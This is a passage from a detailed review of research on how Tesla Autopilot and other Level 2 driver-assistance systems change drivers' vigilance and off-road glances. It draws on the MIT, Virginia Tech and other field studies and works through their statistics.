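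Wang and Zhou have since done part of this with a different dataset of 364 drivers using factory systems or openpilot, a driver assistance program that people add to their own cars. Among episodes in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, they compared those where the system disengaged with others from the same drives where it stayed on. Disengagement was more likely when the gap was closing faster, relative to its size, than their model of human driving predicted. This fits the idea that drivers notice when the system drives differently than they would. But the video shows only the road, so Wang and Zhou couldn't tell whether the people who left the system on were watching.

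Wang and Zhou's results also suggest that a driver can take over promptly by an annotator's standard and still have little room left. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement, because braking takes time to build up.

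### How much can a zero rule out?

A commenter under Rei's post objected that nobody should believe a flat 0% without a confidence interval. When something happens in none of *n* independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*. For 8,729 cases, the upper limit is one late response in roughly 2,900 tricky situations, or one in about 37,000 miles on Autopilot. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases were not independent. A few dozen people supplied all of them, and adding or removing one careless driver could have changed the result.

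The recordings contained no crashes, but this proves little, since crashes are too rare to expect any in 112,500 miles. For the third quarter of 2018, Tesla reported one accident or crash-like event per 3.34 million miles on Autopilot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot*. At that rate the MIT cars would have had about 0.03. Even if Autopilot had been ten times as dangerous, the most likely number would still have been zero. (Teslarati also wrote that the MIT data came from more than a billion miles of driving, which is about 3,000 times the true figure.)

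The labels are also open to doubt. The annotators knew that every clip contained a disengagement, so they may have assumed that the driver was responding to a difficulty on the road, when some drivers may simply have been leaving at their exit. Many takeovers can have other causes. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers after removing turns, lane changes, traffic-light stops and unclear cases. The annotators also discussed each case until they agreed, so the labels don't show how hard the judgements were, and annotators who agree can still be wrong, as Jansen and colleagues found for gaze. The researchers classed the driver as functionally vigilant in every case, which is odd because 4.9% of the responses were "other".

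### Who was driving?

Niedermeyer's main objection in The Drive was that people who answer an appeal on a Tesla forum are likely to be enthusiasts, and that some own shares in the company. He argued that they may drive with special care in a study that could make Autopilot look good. He also objected that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that it did not test the NTSB's criticisms of Autopilot, which were that drivers could use it on unsuitable roads and that it monitored them poorly. He acknowledged that he might be biased, because Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after an earlier criticism.

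Some of this is persuasive. The participant who commented on Slashdot had responded to a flyer at a Tesla service centre, so he was not a random motorist. He also said that he remembered the cameras and paid extra attention only about 1% of the time. That is one man's impression, but it makes a lasting difference between volunteers and other drivers seem more likely than a year of changed behaviour because of the cameras. Niedermeyer's point about the screening and training of people who borrow MIT's cars is weaker here, because the preliminary Autopilot results came from owners, and MIT's training programme included Volvo's and Cadillac's steering systems but not Autopilot.

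The MIT researchers raised several of these problems in their paper, as Niedermeyer acknowledges. They warned that Tesla owners were unusually keen on technology, that the sample had no teenagers or other high-risk groups, and that attention might decline over periods longer than they had studied. They also noted weaknesses in how they labelled tricky situations, in how they measured vigilance, and in the link between that measure and safety. Musk left out these caveats when he quoted the paper on Twitter, although he had previously said that the driver in a serious Autopilot accident was almost always an experienced user who had become complacent. Mueller and colleagues found some support for the concern about time in their trial with lent Model 3s, where drivers looked off the road more as the month went on.

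### Catching hazards while looking away

Even a perfect record of responses would not mean that drivers kept their eyes on the road, because most hazards are visible well before drivers must react. A driver who alternates between looking at the road for 2 seconds and away for 2 seconds, regardless of traffic, will always see a queue that comes into view 8 seconds before they must react. If each look away lasted 3 seconds, the driver would spend 60% of the time looking away instead of 50%, but would still see every such queue in time. An annotator would give both patterns a perfect score.

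The difference appears only with sudden hazards. Suppose a car cuts in and the driver has 1.5 seconds to notice it. With 2-second looks away, the driver misses the car if it appears in the first half-second of a look away, which is 0.5 seconds out of every 4, or about 13% of the time. With 3-second looks away, the chance of missing it more than doubles, to 1.5 seconds out of every 5, or 30%.

More than 90% of the responses in the MIT analysis were anticipatory, so most of the situations probably resembled the queue more than the car cutting in. Real drivers also do better than this imaginary one because they can look away during quiet stretches and watch the road when they expect trouble. Functional vigilance reasonably counts that in their favor, but it doesn't measure how long they look away when they expect nothing to happen.

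MIT researchers later used the recordings to measure drivers' glances. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) focused on the moments when drivers chose to take over. A further analysis of data from the same MIT study found that drivers paid noticeably less attention to the road with Autopilot on, Electrek reported in 2021. That finding is compatible with the 2019 result, since the same owners could have looked away more on easy stretches and still looked up in time for hazards they could see coming.

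## How do Tesla owners' glances change around an Autopilot disengagement?

Tesla owners in an MIT study looked off the road 36% of the time in the seconds before they took over from Autopilot, and 24% of the time just afterwards, when they were driving manually. Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab published that comparison in 2020, followed by two papers in 2021, one that models the glances mathematically and one that also covers what happens when drivers switch Autopilot on. In all three, drivers paid less attention to the road with Autopilot active. It is harder to say how much less they pay on an ordinary stretch of highway, because most of the evidence comes from the half-minute around a takeover.

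### 298 takeovers by 19 owners

The 2020 paper by Morando and colleagues covers 298 highway disengagements, all started by the driver, in cars belonging to 19 owners. Disengagements started by the car are rarer and raise different problems. The paper examines where drivers were looking and what their hands were doing, whether or not anything was wrong, while MIT's 2019 analysis examined whether drivers responded in time when something went wrong.

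Before the takeover, drivers spent 17% of the time looking down or at the centre stack, which holds the large touchscreen. Looking down includes looking at a phone in the lap. In 33% of the events, the driver had no hands on the wheel beforehand, contrary to Tesla's instructions.

The other 19 points of the 36% were other off-road glances, some of which were part of driving well. Morando's team counts looks at the mirrors and side windows as off-road but driving-related, so checking for a car in the next lane adds to the off-road share. Mueller and colleagues count the same looks as on-road, which would lower both the 36% and the 24%.

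The percentages make sense only as shares of time. Drivers have to look away from the road between one on-road glance and the next, so if the researchers had counted glances, about half would have been off-road in both conditions.

The episodes are short. According to Business Insider's *Tesla drivers looked at the road less when using Autopilot* (2021), the later journal paper used the last 20 seconds on Autopilot and the first 10 seconds of manual driving. For the 290 episodes in that paper, this comes to about 97 minutes with Autopilot on and 48 minutes with it off. ScienceAlert wrote that the analysis used data from almost 500,000 miles of travel, but that is roughly the mileage of the whole MIT study. At 65 mph, the coded episodes would cover about 160 miles. (Business Insider, for its part, turned the 290 episodes into 290 drivers.)

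### Building a simulated driver

The journal paper *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that can generate glance sequences like the recorded ones. It was built because engineers who want to test a warning system in simulation need a virtual driver who looks away as often, and for as long, as real drivers do, and an average such as "36% off-road" is not enough to build one.

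The model has two parts. One gives the duration of a glance, depending on the area the driver is looking at and whether Autopilot is on. The other gives the probability that the driver will look at each of the other areas next. The researchers call a move from one area to another a transition. The table below illustrates transition probabilities with invented numbers and, for simplicity, only three areas.

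| Looking now at | Next: road | Next: mirror or window | Next: screen or lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | – | 40% | 60% |
| Mirror or window | 85% | – | 15% |
| Screen or lap | 90% | 10% | – |

To generate 20 seconds of driving, a computer starts with the driver looking at the road and draws a duration at random from the distribution for that area, say 3.4 seconds. It then draws the next area from the first row of the table. Suppose it gets the screen, and draws a duration of 1.6 seconds. The third row now applies, and the driver most likely looks back at the road. A full run might be:

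- road 3.4 s, screen 1.6 s
- road 2.2 s, mirror 0.7 s, screen 2.3 s
- road 4.1 s, screen 1.2 s
- road 4.5 s

This imaginary driver spends 5.8 of the 20 seconds (29%) looking off the road and takes one long glance. In the second line, the driver looks from the mirror to the screen without looking at the road in between. Together, these two glances take the driver's eyes off the road for 3 seconds, though neither is alarming by itself. A model that included glance durations but not transitions would not capture this combined time off the road.

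### Why the model is multilevel and Bayesian

The 2020 paper averages about 16 takeovers per owner, each with several glances. Because glances by the same person are more alike than glances by different people, an ordinary regression would wrongly treat them all as independent and make the results look more certain than they are. Morando's team used mixed-effects (multilevel) models, which allow each driver a different typical behaviour and estimate how much drivers vary around the group average.

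These models also protect against reading too much into a driver who appears only a few times. In the simplest case, the estimate for one driver is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (driver's own mean) + (1 − w) × (group mean), where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of glances recorded for that driver, and k is larger the more each driver's own glances vary and the less drivers differ from each other. Suppose the group mean is 1.0 second, k is 10, and two drivers both average 2.2 seconds, one over 5 glances and the other over 90. For the first driver, w is one third and the estimate is 1.4 seconds. For the second, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 2.08 seconds. The first driver's estimate is closer to the group mean because an average of only 5 glances is more likely to be high by chance.

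A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and narrows that range as data come in. This helps with rare events. If annotators saw 12 glances at the left mirror and none led straight to the touchscreen, a simple count would put the probability of that transition at zero, and no simulated driver would ever make it. A Bayesian estimate that started by treating all probabilities as equally likely would be 1 in 14, or about 7%. That may be too high, but it allows for something drivers surely do now and then.

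A Bayesian analysis also gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best guess. A simulation can draw a new set of values for each run, so the simulated glances reflect the uncertainty about the drivers. Morando had already used this approach with Victor and Dozza in the study of Swedish Volvo drivers, where they fitted Bayesian mixed-effects models to eye-tracker data.

Researchers check a model like this by simulating many episodes and comparing them with the recorded ones. They might compare the proportion of drivers looking at the road in each second before and after the takeover, or how long glances at each area last. If the recorded values fall within the spread of the simulated ones, the model reproduces that aspect of behaviour. Morando and colleagues report that their model reproduces the observed glance pattern across drivers.

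That test is necessary but not very hard, because the model's durations and probabilities come from the same 290 episodes. Predicting the glances of owners outside that data would be harder. A model based on transitions can also leave out what the driver was doing before the current glance. Someone typing a message looks up at the road and then back at the phone several times in a row. If the next glance area depends only on the current one, the simulated driver is as likely to check a mirror after each look up as a driver who isn't typing. The model could then get the total time off the road right but produce too few of the bursts of repeated off-road glances that go with a visual-manual task.

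### Looks at the screen and the lap

Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. Glances down or to the centre stack were the most frequent and the longest, and 22% of them lasted more than 2 seconds. Drivers glanced at the mirrors and side windows less often with Autopilot on. They looked at the road for about as long between off-road glances as in manual driving, so they did not make up for the extra time spent looking away.

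In their study of Mercedes test cars, Ebel and colleagues cite two more figures from this work, a 0.3-second increase in mean glance duration and a 425% increase in the proportion of long glances. The second figure is consistent with reports in Business Insider and ScienceAlert that long glances made up 22% of looks at the screen or lap with Autopilot on and 4% with it off. A 425% increase from 4.2%, which rounds to 4%, gives about 22%.

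The difference is 18 percentage points, which is large. The 425% increase is less reliable because it depends on very few long glances during manual driving. If drivers looked away for about one second at a time, 48 minutes of manual driving with a 24% off-road share would contain about 700 off-road glances. If 40% of those were to the screen or lap, about 12 would have lasted more than 2 seconds. Five more glances that long, perhaps all from one driver, would have cut the increase to about 270%.

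The 0.3-second increase is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Ebel and colleagues mention it just after a remark about glances down and to the centre stack, but don't say outright which glances it covers. If glance durations follow the log-normal curve described earlier, with the spread of 0.5 from the Swedish data, the mean must be about 0.95 seconds for 4.2% of glances to last more than 2 seconds, and about 1.54 seconds for 22% to do so. That is an increase of about 0.6 seconds. An increase of 0.3 seconds, to a mean of 1.25 seconds, would put only 12% of glances over 2 seconds, and no log-normal curve with that mean can put more than about 17% there, whatever its spread.

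The 0.3 seconds probably covers all off-road glances, including quick looks at the mirrors, and the 22% covers only looks at the screen and lap. Most glances may also have stayed the same length while a minority became much longer, in which case the mean is a poor summary of what changed.

Together, the two papers suggest that drivers about to take over from Autopilot took a long look at the screen or lap roughly every 40 seconds. Looking there 17% of the time amounts to about 10 seconds a minute, or about seven glances at the mean length of about 1.5 seconds. Of those glances, 22% were long, or about one and a half a minute.

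### Can longer glances alone take the share from 24% to 36%?

Longer off-road glances alone could raise the off-road share from 24% to 36% only if they grew by much more than 0.3 seconds. At a 24% share, a driver who looks away for 1.0 second at a time looks at the road for 3.17 seconds in between. If those looks at the road stay the same length, a 36% share requires looking away for 1.78 seconds each time, which is 78% longer.

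An extra 0.3 seconds would take this driver only to 29%. The starting value of 1.0 second is an assumption, but it doesn't affect the conclusion much. For an extra 0.3 seconds to be a 78% increase, the average off-road glance in manual driving would have to last less than 0.4 seconds, which is unrealistically short.

Something else must also have changed, possibly the mix of glances. If drivers look less at the mirrors and more at the screen, the average off-road glance gets longer even if no single kind of glance does. For example, if half the off-road glances in manual driving are to mirrors and last 0.8 seconds, and half are to the screen and last 1.2 seconds, the average is 1.0 seconds. If each kind lasts 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on, and three quarters are now to the screen, the average rises to 1.4 seconds. Drivers may also have moved more often from one off-road area straight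 to another, and "little difference" in the looks at the road could still mean a small one. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above | Off-road time between looks at the road | Look at the road | Off-road share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 1.00 s | 3.17 s | 24% |
| Each kind of off-road glance lasts 0.3 s longer | 1.30 s | 3.17 s | 29% |
| More of them are to the screen or lap | 1.40 s | 3.17 s | 31% |
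| 20% more off-road glances between looks at the road | 1.68 s | 3.17 s | 35% |
| Looks at the road are 5% shorter | 1.68 s | 3.01 s | 36% |

Other combinations would also give 36%, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which is right. They do rule out the simplest explanation, that drivers keep looking at the same things as before but for 0.3 seconds longer each time. Morando and colleagues reached a similar view from the model, in which glances at different areas changed in frequency as well as duration.

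A driver-monitoring camera that warns only about single glances over some limit would catch the long looks at the screen. It would miss much of the extra time drivers spend looking away from the road if that time came from more glances of ordinary length, one after another.

### The change comes at once

If complacency built up gradually during a drive, drivers would look away only a little in the first minute after switching Autopilot on and more in the twentieth.

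The conference paper *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) used data from 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to compare three parts of a drive on Autopilot: the moments around switching it on, steady use, and the moments around a driver-initiated disengagement. Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, glances down and to the centre stack rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both stayed at about the new level until drivers approached the next disengagement.

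Time with the system on does not explain the change, at least within a single drive, because the drivers' behavior changed in the first moments, before fatigue or boredom could have had much effect. They were owners with experience of the system, so they may have already learned how much they thought they could look away, and looked away that much whenever they switched it on. People using Autopilot for the first time might well behave differently from these owners.

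(The 32% is ambiguous. If it means 32 percentage points, drivers went hands-free for about a third of the time or more, which would fit the 33% of takeovers in 2020 that began with no hands on the wheel. If it means 32% more than before, the change was much smaller.)

If drivers' glances change immediately, timed reminders come late. Tesla's 2016 software, for example, allowed two or three minutes at highway speeds before the first reminder, and these drivers would have been looking away more for nearly all of that time.

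It also leaves the direction of cause and effect open. Drivers may look away because Autopilot is on, or they may switch it on because they want to read a message or find a podcast. The recordings would show the same sudden jump in glances at the screen or lap in either case, and both probably happen. The second case has different safety implications, because some of those drivers would have picked up the phone anyway, without Autopilot steering.

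In the first few seconds, some glances are probably drivers checking the car's displays to see that Autopilot has come on. These checks can't explain much of the change, because a check takes a moment and the higher level lasted for the rest of the drive.

The two 2021 papers don't independently confirm the 2020 one, because all three draw on a small group of Tesla owners in the MIT study, and the journal paper's 290 episodes come from the same set of takeovers as the 298. The 2020 paper found that drivers looked at the screen and lap 17% of the time, and the conference paper found a little over 18%. The similar figures show that the method gives consistent results, but not that other drivers would do the same.

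### What drivers were about to do

Drivers usually have a reason for taking over from Autopilot, and that reason may affect where they look before they do. The 36% figure comes entirely from the seconds before a takeover, so it may not represent where drivers look during the rest of their time on Autopilot.

Some idea of the reasons comes from Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, who examined 525 Autopilot takeovers by eight men in the MIT study. They had a program group the takeovers by how the car moved in the next 10 seconds, and then looked at the road and traffic. The two largest groups were:

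- 324 "normal" takeovers at an average of 63 mph, with little change in speed or steering afterwards. In 40% of them the car was on a ramp or a smaller road within a minute.
- 119 "braking" takeovers at an average of 52 mph, after which the car slowed by about 17 mph. In 50% of them the car was on a ramp or smaller road within a minute. Where there was no exit, slow traffic often lay ahead.

Most of the remaining takeovers came in slow traffic, close behind another car. Across all the groups, 42% of the takeovers came within a minute of leaving the highway. Curves preceded more than half the takeovers in every group. That figure may be too high, because Yang and colleagues counted a road as curved whenever the steering wheel stayed on one side of centre for 10 seconds, and a slight camber could cause that. An earlier analysis of two Tesla drivers on 98 trips, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction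 using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), linked even small changes in steering and speed to disengagements. It describes these changes as causes, which is doubtful because drivers can switch Autosteer off by turning the wheel.

Drivers can start preparing well before they take control. A driver planning to take the next exit, for example, might put the phone down, look for the sign and check the lane to the right. Zhao and Gershon (2026), in *From Prediction to Design*, found signs of such preparation in 1,565 transfers of control by 16 experienced drivers. In the seconds before taking over, drivers did fewer secondary tasks and had their hands on the wheel more. The car was slowing, there were more vehicles around it, and the road was often losing a lane. In *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, Wu (2026) describes the changes as detectable several seconds before the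 transfer.

Zhao and Gershon trained a neural network to predict from these signs whether a driver was about to take over or switch the system on. It was right 78% of the time using only the surroundings, 86% when it also had the car's motion, and 92% when it had the driver's behaviour as well. This is good evidence that drivers act differently before the two events, but weaker evidence about how much the last seconds on Autopilot differ from the middle of a long, dull stretch. The conference paper is more useful on that question, because drivers in that study kept up their new habits only until they approached a disengagement.

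Both findings suggest that 36% underestimates how much drivers look off the road during ordinary Autopilot use. If drivers prepare for 5 seconds before taking over and look off the road for 20% of that time, they must have looked away for 41% of the previous 15 seconds to average 36% over the full 20. The preparation time and the 20% are guesses, but any period of closer attention during the 20 seconds lowers the average.

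The 20 seconds before a disengagement are also a small part of the drive. The totals in the 2019 analysis work out to one disengagement for every six miles on Autopilot, or one every five and a half minutes at 65 mph. The last 20 seconds therefore make up only about 6% of a typical stretch, and finding out how drivers behaved in the other 94% requires other data.

### The manual side of the comparison

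The 24% has the same problem, because it comes from the seconds just after a takeover. In Yang's braking group, the drivers who left the highway reached the ramp an average of 15 seconds after taking over. For such a driver, the 10 seconds of manual driving that Morando's team measured would be the approach to an exit, when few people look for a song. The 24% may therefore be lower than the share for manual driving on an open highway, which would exaggerate the contrast with Autopilot.

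Drivers check their mirrors more when they are about to leave the highway or change lanes, and these glances count as off-road, so they raise the 24% figure. Driving-related glances were rarer with Autopilot on, but this may be partly because drivers checked their mirrors more when they took over to change lanes, rather than because they neglected them beforehand.

Preparation makes the Autopilot figure too low and the gap too small. A demanding road after the takeover makes the gap too large, while extra mirror checks reduce it. The 36% and 24% figures alone are not enough to tell which of these biases is strongest.

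Drivers looked away more when Autopilot came on, the moment the conference paper examines, and less when it went off. This is what one would expect if the system, or the decision to use it, made the difference. If drivers simply looked away more as a trip went on, they would also have looked away more after a disengagement.

Differences in road conditions can still distort comparisons between glances with Autopilot on and glances just before or after it. Zhao and Gershon found that before drivers switched automation on, the car was often accelerating and the road was gaining lanes, as happens when a driver joins a highway. Manual driving just before Autopilot tends to include the busy work of getting onto the road, and manual driving just after it often includes getting off. Neither shows well how the same driver would look around while steering by hand on the quieter stretch in between.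 Limiting the sample to free-flowing traffic removes the worst cases, but it still leaves merges and exits on otherwise clear roads.

Morando's team said that the drivers were not necessarily distracted, because their behaviour "cannot be assessed in isolation of the driving situation", Business Insider reports. The researchers added that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation needs to be as safe as one in a conventional car. They suggested that drivers might misunderstand what the system can do, and that its good performance most of the time might reinforce the mistake, according to ScienceAlert. The glance data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if drivers understood the system's limits and chose to look away when the road was clear. To find out how much of the change is due to the system and how much to the clear road, researchers need glance data from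 manual driving on equally quiet stretches.

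## Do studies of other drivers and other cars find the same shift?

Owners of other cars also look away from the road more when a Level 2 system is on. In a study of 30 owners in Virginia, the off-road share was 13% with the system off and 20% with it on. But 120 people from the same region who borrowed cars for a month looked away about as much with the system on as with it off, and by some measures more when driving manually. Researchers also disagree about whether off-road glances get longer in general or drivers just take a few more very long ones.

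### Tesla drivers outside the MIT study

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable doing. Overall, the drivers looked at the forward road 74% of the time and at the instrument panel, where the Model S shows Autopilot's status, 13% of the time. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances and spent longer looking away during their worst clusters, or runs of several off-road glances close together. Gaspar and Carney call these "outlier" glances, meaning that the change was in the extremes.

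Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, recorded 16 Tesla owners in their own cars for three days. All of them used Autopilot daily, mostly on highways. Their off-road glances were somewhat similar to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but much more variable. Radio tuning is a common benchmark for acceptable distraction, but the comparison is only partly reassuring, because tuning a radio takes a dozen or so glances and a highway trip on Autopilot can last an hour. The comparison also doesn't show where the same owners looked when they drove manually.

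The owners fell into two groups, those who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and those who mostly kept them off. Where they looked was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a weak link, but the result supports the NTSB's objection that a torque sensor in the steering wheel is a poor check on attention.

*Effects of Distraction in On-Road Level 2 Automated Driving* (2021) took place on a test track, despite its title. Its 36 participants drove a Tesla Model S manually and on Autopilot while doing secondary tasks. The tasks were part of the experiment, so the results can't show how often people look away by choice.

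### Thirty owners in Virginia

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, made a closer like-for-like comparison than the MIT papers. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, where they worked, had fitted cameras to the cars of 50 owners around Washington, DC, for about a year each. They used the 30 cars in which software could read the dashboard icons reliably. Twelve were Teslas, and the rest were Acuras, Hondas, Hyundais, Fords, a Chrysler and a Jeep.

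The researchers picked 200 ten-second clips in which adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were both on. They paired each with a clip of the same driver in which both were available but off. The clips in each pair came from the same part of the day and the same part of the week (weekday or weekend), and their speeds were within 5 mph of each other. The researchers took no more than one clip from any trip, so that one trip when a driver was tired or busy could not distort the result.

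Drivers looked off the road for an average of 1.29 seconds per clip with the systems off and 2.02 seconds with them on. These figures include looks at the mirrors and instrument panel, but drivers spent 0.63 of the extra 0.73 seconds looking at things unrelated to driving, such as a phone, a passenger or the centre console.

In Dunn and colleagues' study, drivers looked away about 10 times a minute for an average of 0.77 seconds with the systems off, and about 13 times a minute for an average of 0.95 seconds with them on. The extra time therefore came in roughly equal parts from more glances and from longer ones. The average lengths are calculated from the study's totals, because Dunn and colleagues don't report them.

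The proportion of long glances rose from 0.2% to 4.4%, but the first figure is based on too few glances to support a claim of a 22-fold increase. It represents a single long glance among only about 330 off-road glances in the clips with the systems off. The proportions were 1.9% and 3.2% in two other sets of comparison clips, which the team used to study each system separately. Pooling all three sets gives about 1.3%, so a threefold increase is a more sensible estimate.

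Neither system had this effect by itself. The off-road share was 13.0% without adaptive cruise control and 14.8% with it, but the difference could be due to chance. The share was slightly lower with only lane keeping on than without it. These comparisons used fewer clips, but they fit the idea that a driver who still has to steer or judge the gap ahead can't safely look away as much.

Several of the cars had only lane keeping assistance, not the lane centring of a true Level 2 system. The Teslas steered continuously, so they should show the effect more clearly. With the systems on, 9.3% of Tesla drivers' glances at things unrelated to driving were long, compared with 6.7% for the whole group. But that 6.7% represents only about 13 glances, so the difference is weak evidence at best of a clearer effect in the Teslas.

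The pairing did not account for road type or traffic, and, like the MIT data, it cannot establish cause and effect. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that some owners may have switched the systems on in order to do something else. They also point out that if someone is going to use a phone at the wheel, it may be better that the car is steering.

*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) is a second analysis, of 19 drivers from the same 50-car fleet. These drivers also spent more time looking away when the systems were on, and were more likely to be browsing on their phones. The agreement is unsurprising, since many of the same drivers must be in both analyses.

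### On roads with junctions

Most glance studies concentrate on highways, where Level 2 systems work best. In *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) studied roads with driveways, car-park exits and crossings. They used 771 clips of 30 seconds each from 12 Tesla owners in the same Virginia fleet. Autopilot was on in 439 of the clips.

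Every comparison used two definitions of an off-road glance. The first includes any glance that isn't straight ahead. The second treats glances at the mirrors, side windows and instrument cluster as on-road, and is closer to a measure of distraction.

| Average per 30-second clip | Everything but straight ahead: off | On | Unrelated to driving: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time looking away | 4.6 s | 6.9 s | 2.1 s | 3.9 s |
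| Number of looks away | 5.9 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Longest look away | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |

All the differences are statistically significant. The drivers did not do significantly more secondary tasks with Autopilot on, so they may have done much the same tasks but looked at them more.

The result at junctions is more worrying. In manual driving, these owners looked away less often when they were about to go straight through a junction than on an open stretch. With Autopilot on, they looked away less often only when they were about to turn. In the clips that ended with the car going straight through, they spent 3.7 seconds longer looking away with Autopilot on than in manual driving. In the clips that ended with a turn, the difference was 0.3 seconds and could be chance.

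The turns are probably a special case, because Autosteer didn't make turns at junctions, so the drivers must have taken over. Supervision matters when the car goes straight through, because another vehicle may cross its path, as the truck did near Williston. The evidence is thin, because only 50 clips show manual driving straight through a junction, all from some of these 12 people. But it suggests that owners judged the risk by how much of the driving they had to do themselves, although the hazard was the same whoever was steering.

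Anderson and colleagues also had 146 ten-second clips of the same people on controlled-access highways, which they compared with the last ten seconds of the clips from other roads. On the highways, drivers looked at things unrelated to driving for 0.95 seconds longer per clip when Autopilot was on. The increase on the other roads was 0.30 seconds, which was not significant. Part of this gap arises because a third of the clips from other roads ended at a junction, so their last ten seconds were the busiest. Over the full 30 seconds, the increase on those roads was about 0.6 seconds per ten seconds. The shift still appears larger on highways, but it also occurs on roads for which Tesla never intended Autosteer.

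### Newcomers who looked away more when they were steering

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) reports a field trial, also run at Virginia Tech, that lent ten cars, two each from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo, to 120 people for four weeks each. The volunteers drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed control on. Most had little or no experience of such systems. Russell's team found no relation between how often the volunteers did other things at the wheel and whether the systems were on.

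Dunn and colleagues later analysed about 3,750 clips from these recordings, each 15 seconds long. The table shows the results alongside those for the owners.

| Measure | Owners: off | Owners: on | Newcomers: off | Newcomers: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road share | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Time on things unrelated to driving | 4.4% | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Longest look away, in clips that had one | 0.94 s | 1.35 s | 1.40 s | 1.22 s |
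| Off-road glances over 2 s | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Clips with a secondary task | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |

The newcomers' results differed from the owners' in more than size. In manual driving, the newcomers took significantly longer looks away from the road, spent significantly more time looking at things unrelated to driving, and did significantly more secondary tasks. The difference in total off-road time was not significant.

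Dunn and colleagues propose that the contrast comes from experience. In their account, drivers go through a "novelty" phase, in which they test the system and don't fully trust it, and later come to rely on it, perhaps too much. Four weeks may be too short to get past the first phase. To support this, they reanalyzed the owners' data without the five people who had owned their cars for less than three months when they joined. Among the rest, the odds of doing a task that needed the eyes or hands were twice as high with the systems on. For the whole group they were 1.8 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.7, so the difference between 1.8 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

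The trial by Mueller and colleagues is better evidence for a novelty phase, because its first-time users looked away more as the month went on. The results from the ten Iowa commuters are harder to reconcile with one, because they drove the Tesla for only a week and still took longer looks away with Autopilot on.

The newcomers' own figures also fit poorly with an explanation based on distrust. Their off-road share rose significantly, from 14.7% with only one of the two systems on to 16.8% with both on. People who distrusted automation should have watched the road most closely when the car was doing the most. The high figure for manual driving stands out, which suggests that something about the manual clips was different.

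Several things may explain the newcomers' results. The researchers paired the owners' clips by driver, time of day and speed, but for the newcomers they required only that the car was going faster than 40 mph on a road with visible lane markings. The newcomers' manual clips may therefore have come from different people in different surroundings. The newcomers had also just had an hour and a half of instruction on systems that needed supervision, which may have made them careful whenever they switched one on. They were also driving unfamiliar cars, which could explain why they looked away so much overall, but not why they did so more in manual driving.

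Newer work supports the point about unfamiliar cars but doesn't settle the argument. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four datasets: one of newcomers, two of experienced users and one of people in cars without automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when a Level 2 system was on than when it was available but off. Newcomers spent longer than experienced users on tasks involving the centre stack or instrument panel. These results describe what drivers were doing, not where they looked, and talking to a passenger counts as a task even if the driver never turns to look.

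By contrast, *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) found no sizeable differences in behaviour between periods of Level 2 use and general driving. Safe-D, a US university research centre for transport safety, published the report, which covers 47 vehicles from Virginia Tech's Level 2 research.

The owners' results deserve more weight when judging how people behave in cars they know, because the clips were better matched and the drivers had settled habits. The newcomers are the larger group, and their results show that drivers don't automatically look away more when the car steers. Pairing the newcomers' clips in the same way as the owners' would show how much of the difference between the two groups is real.

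The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger planned project that may help answer this question. It would use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, partly to examine whether people switch on a Level 2 system because they are about to do something distracting. The plan includes no results.

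### Volvos in Sweden, Teslas and BMWs in the Netherlands

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, used the eye-tracker recordings from ten Swedish Volvos to describe drivers' everyday glances, both in manual driving and when adaptive cruise control and a lane keeping aid were on together. They found that glances depended closely on the situation, including whether the assistance was on, whether there was a car ahead and whether it was dark.

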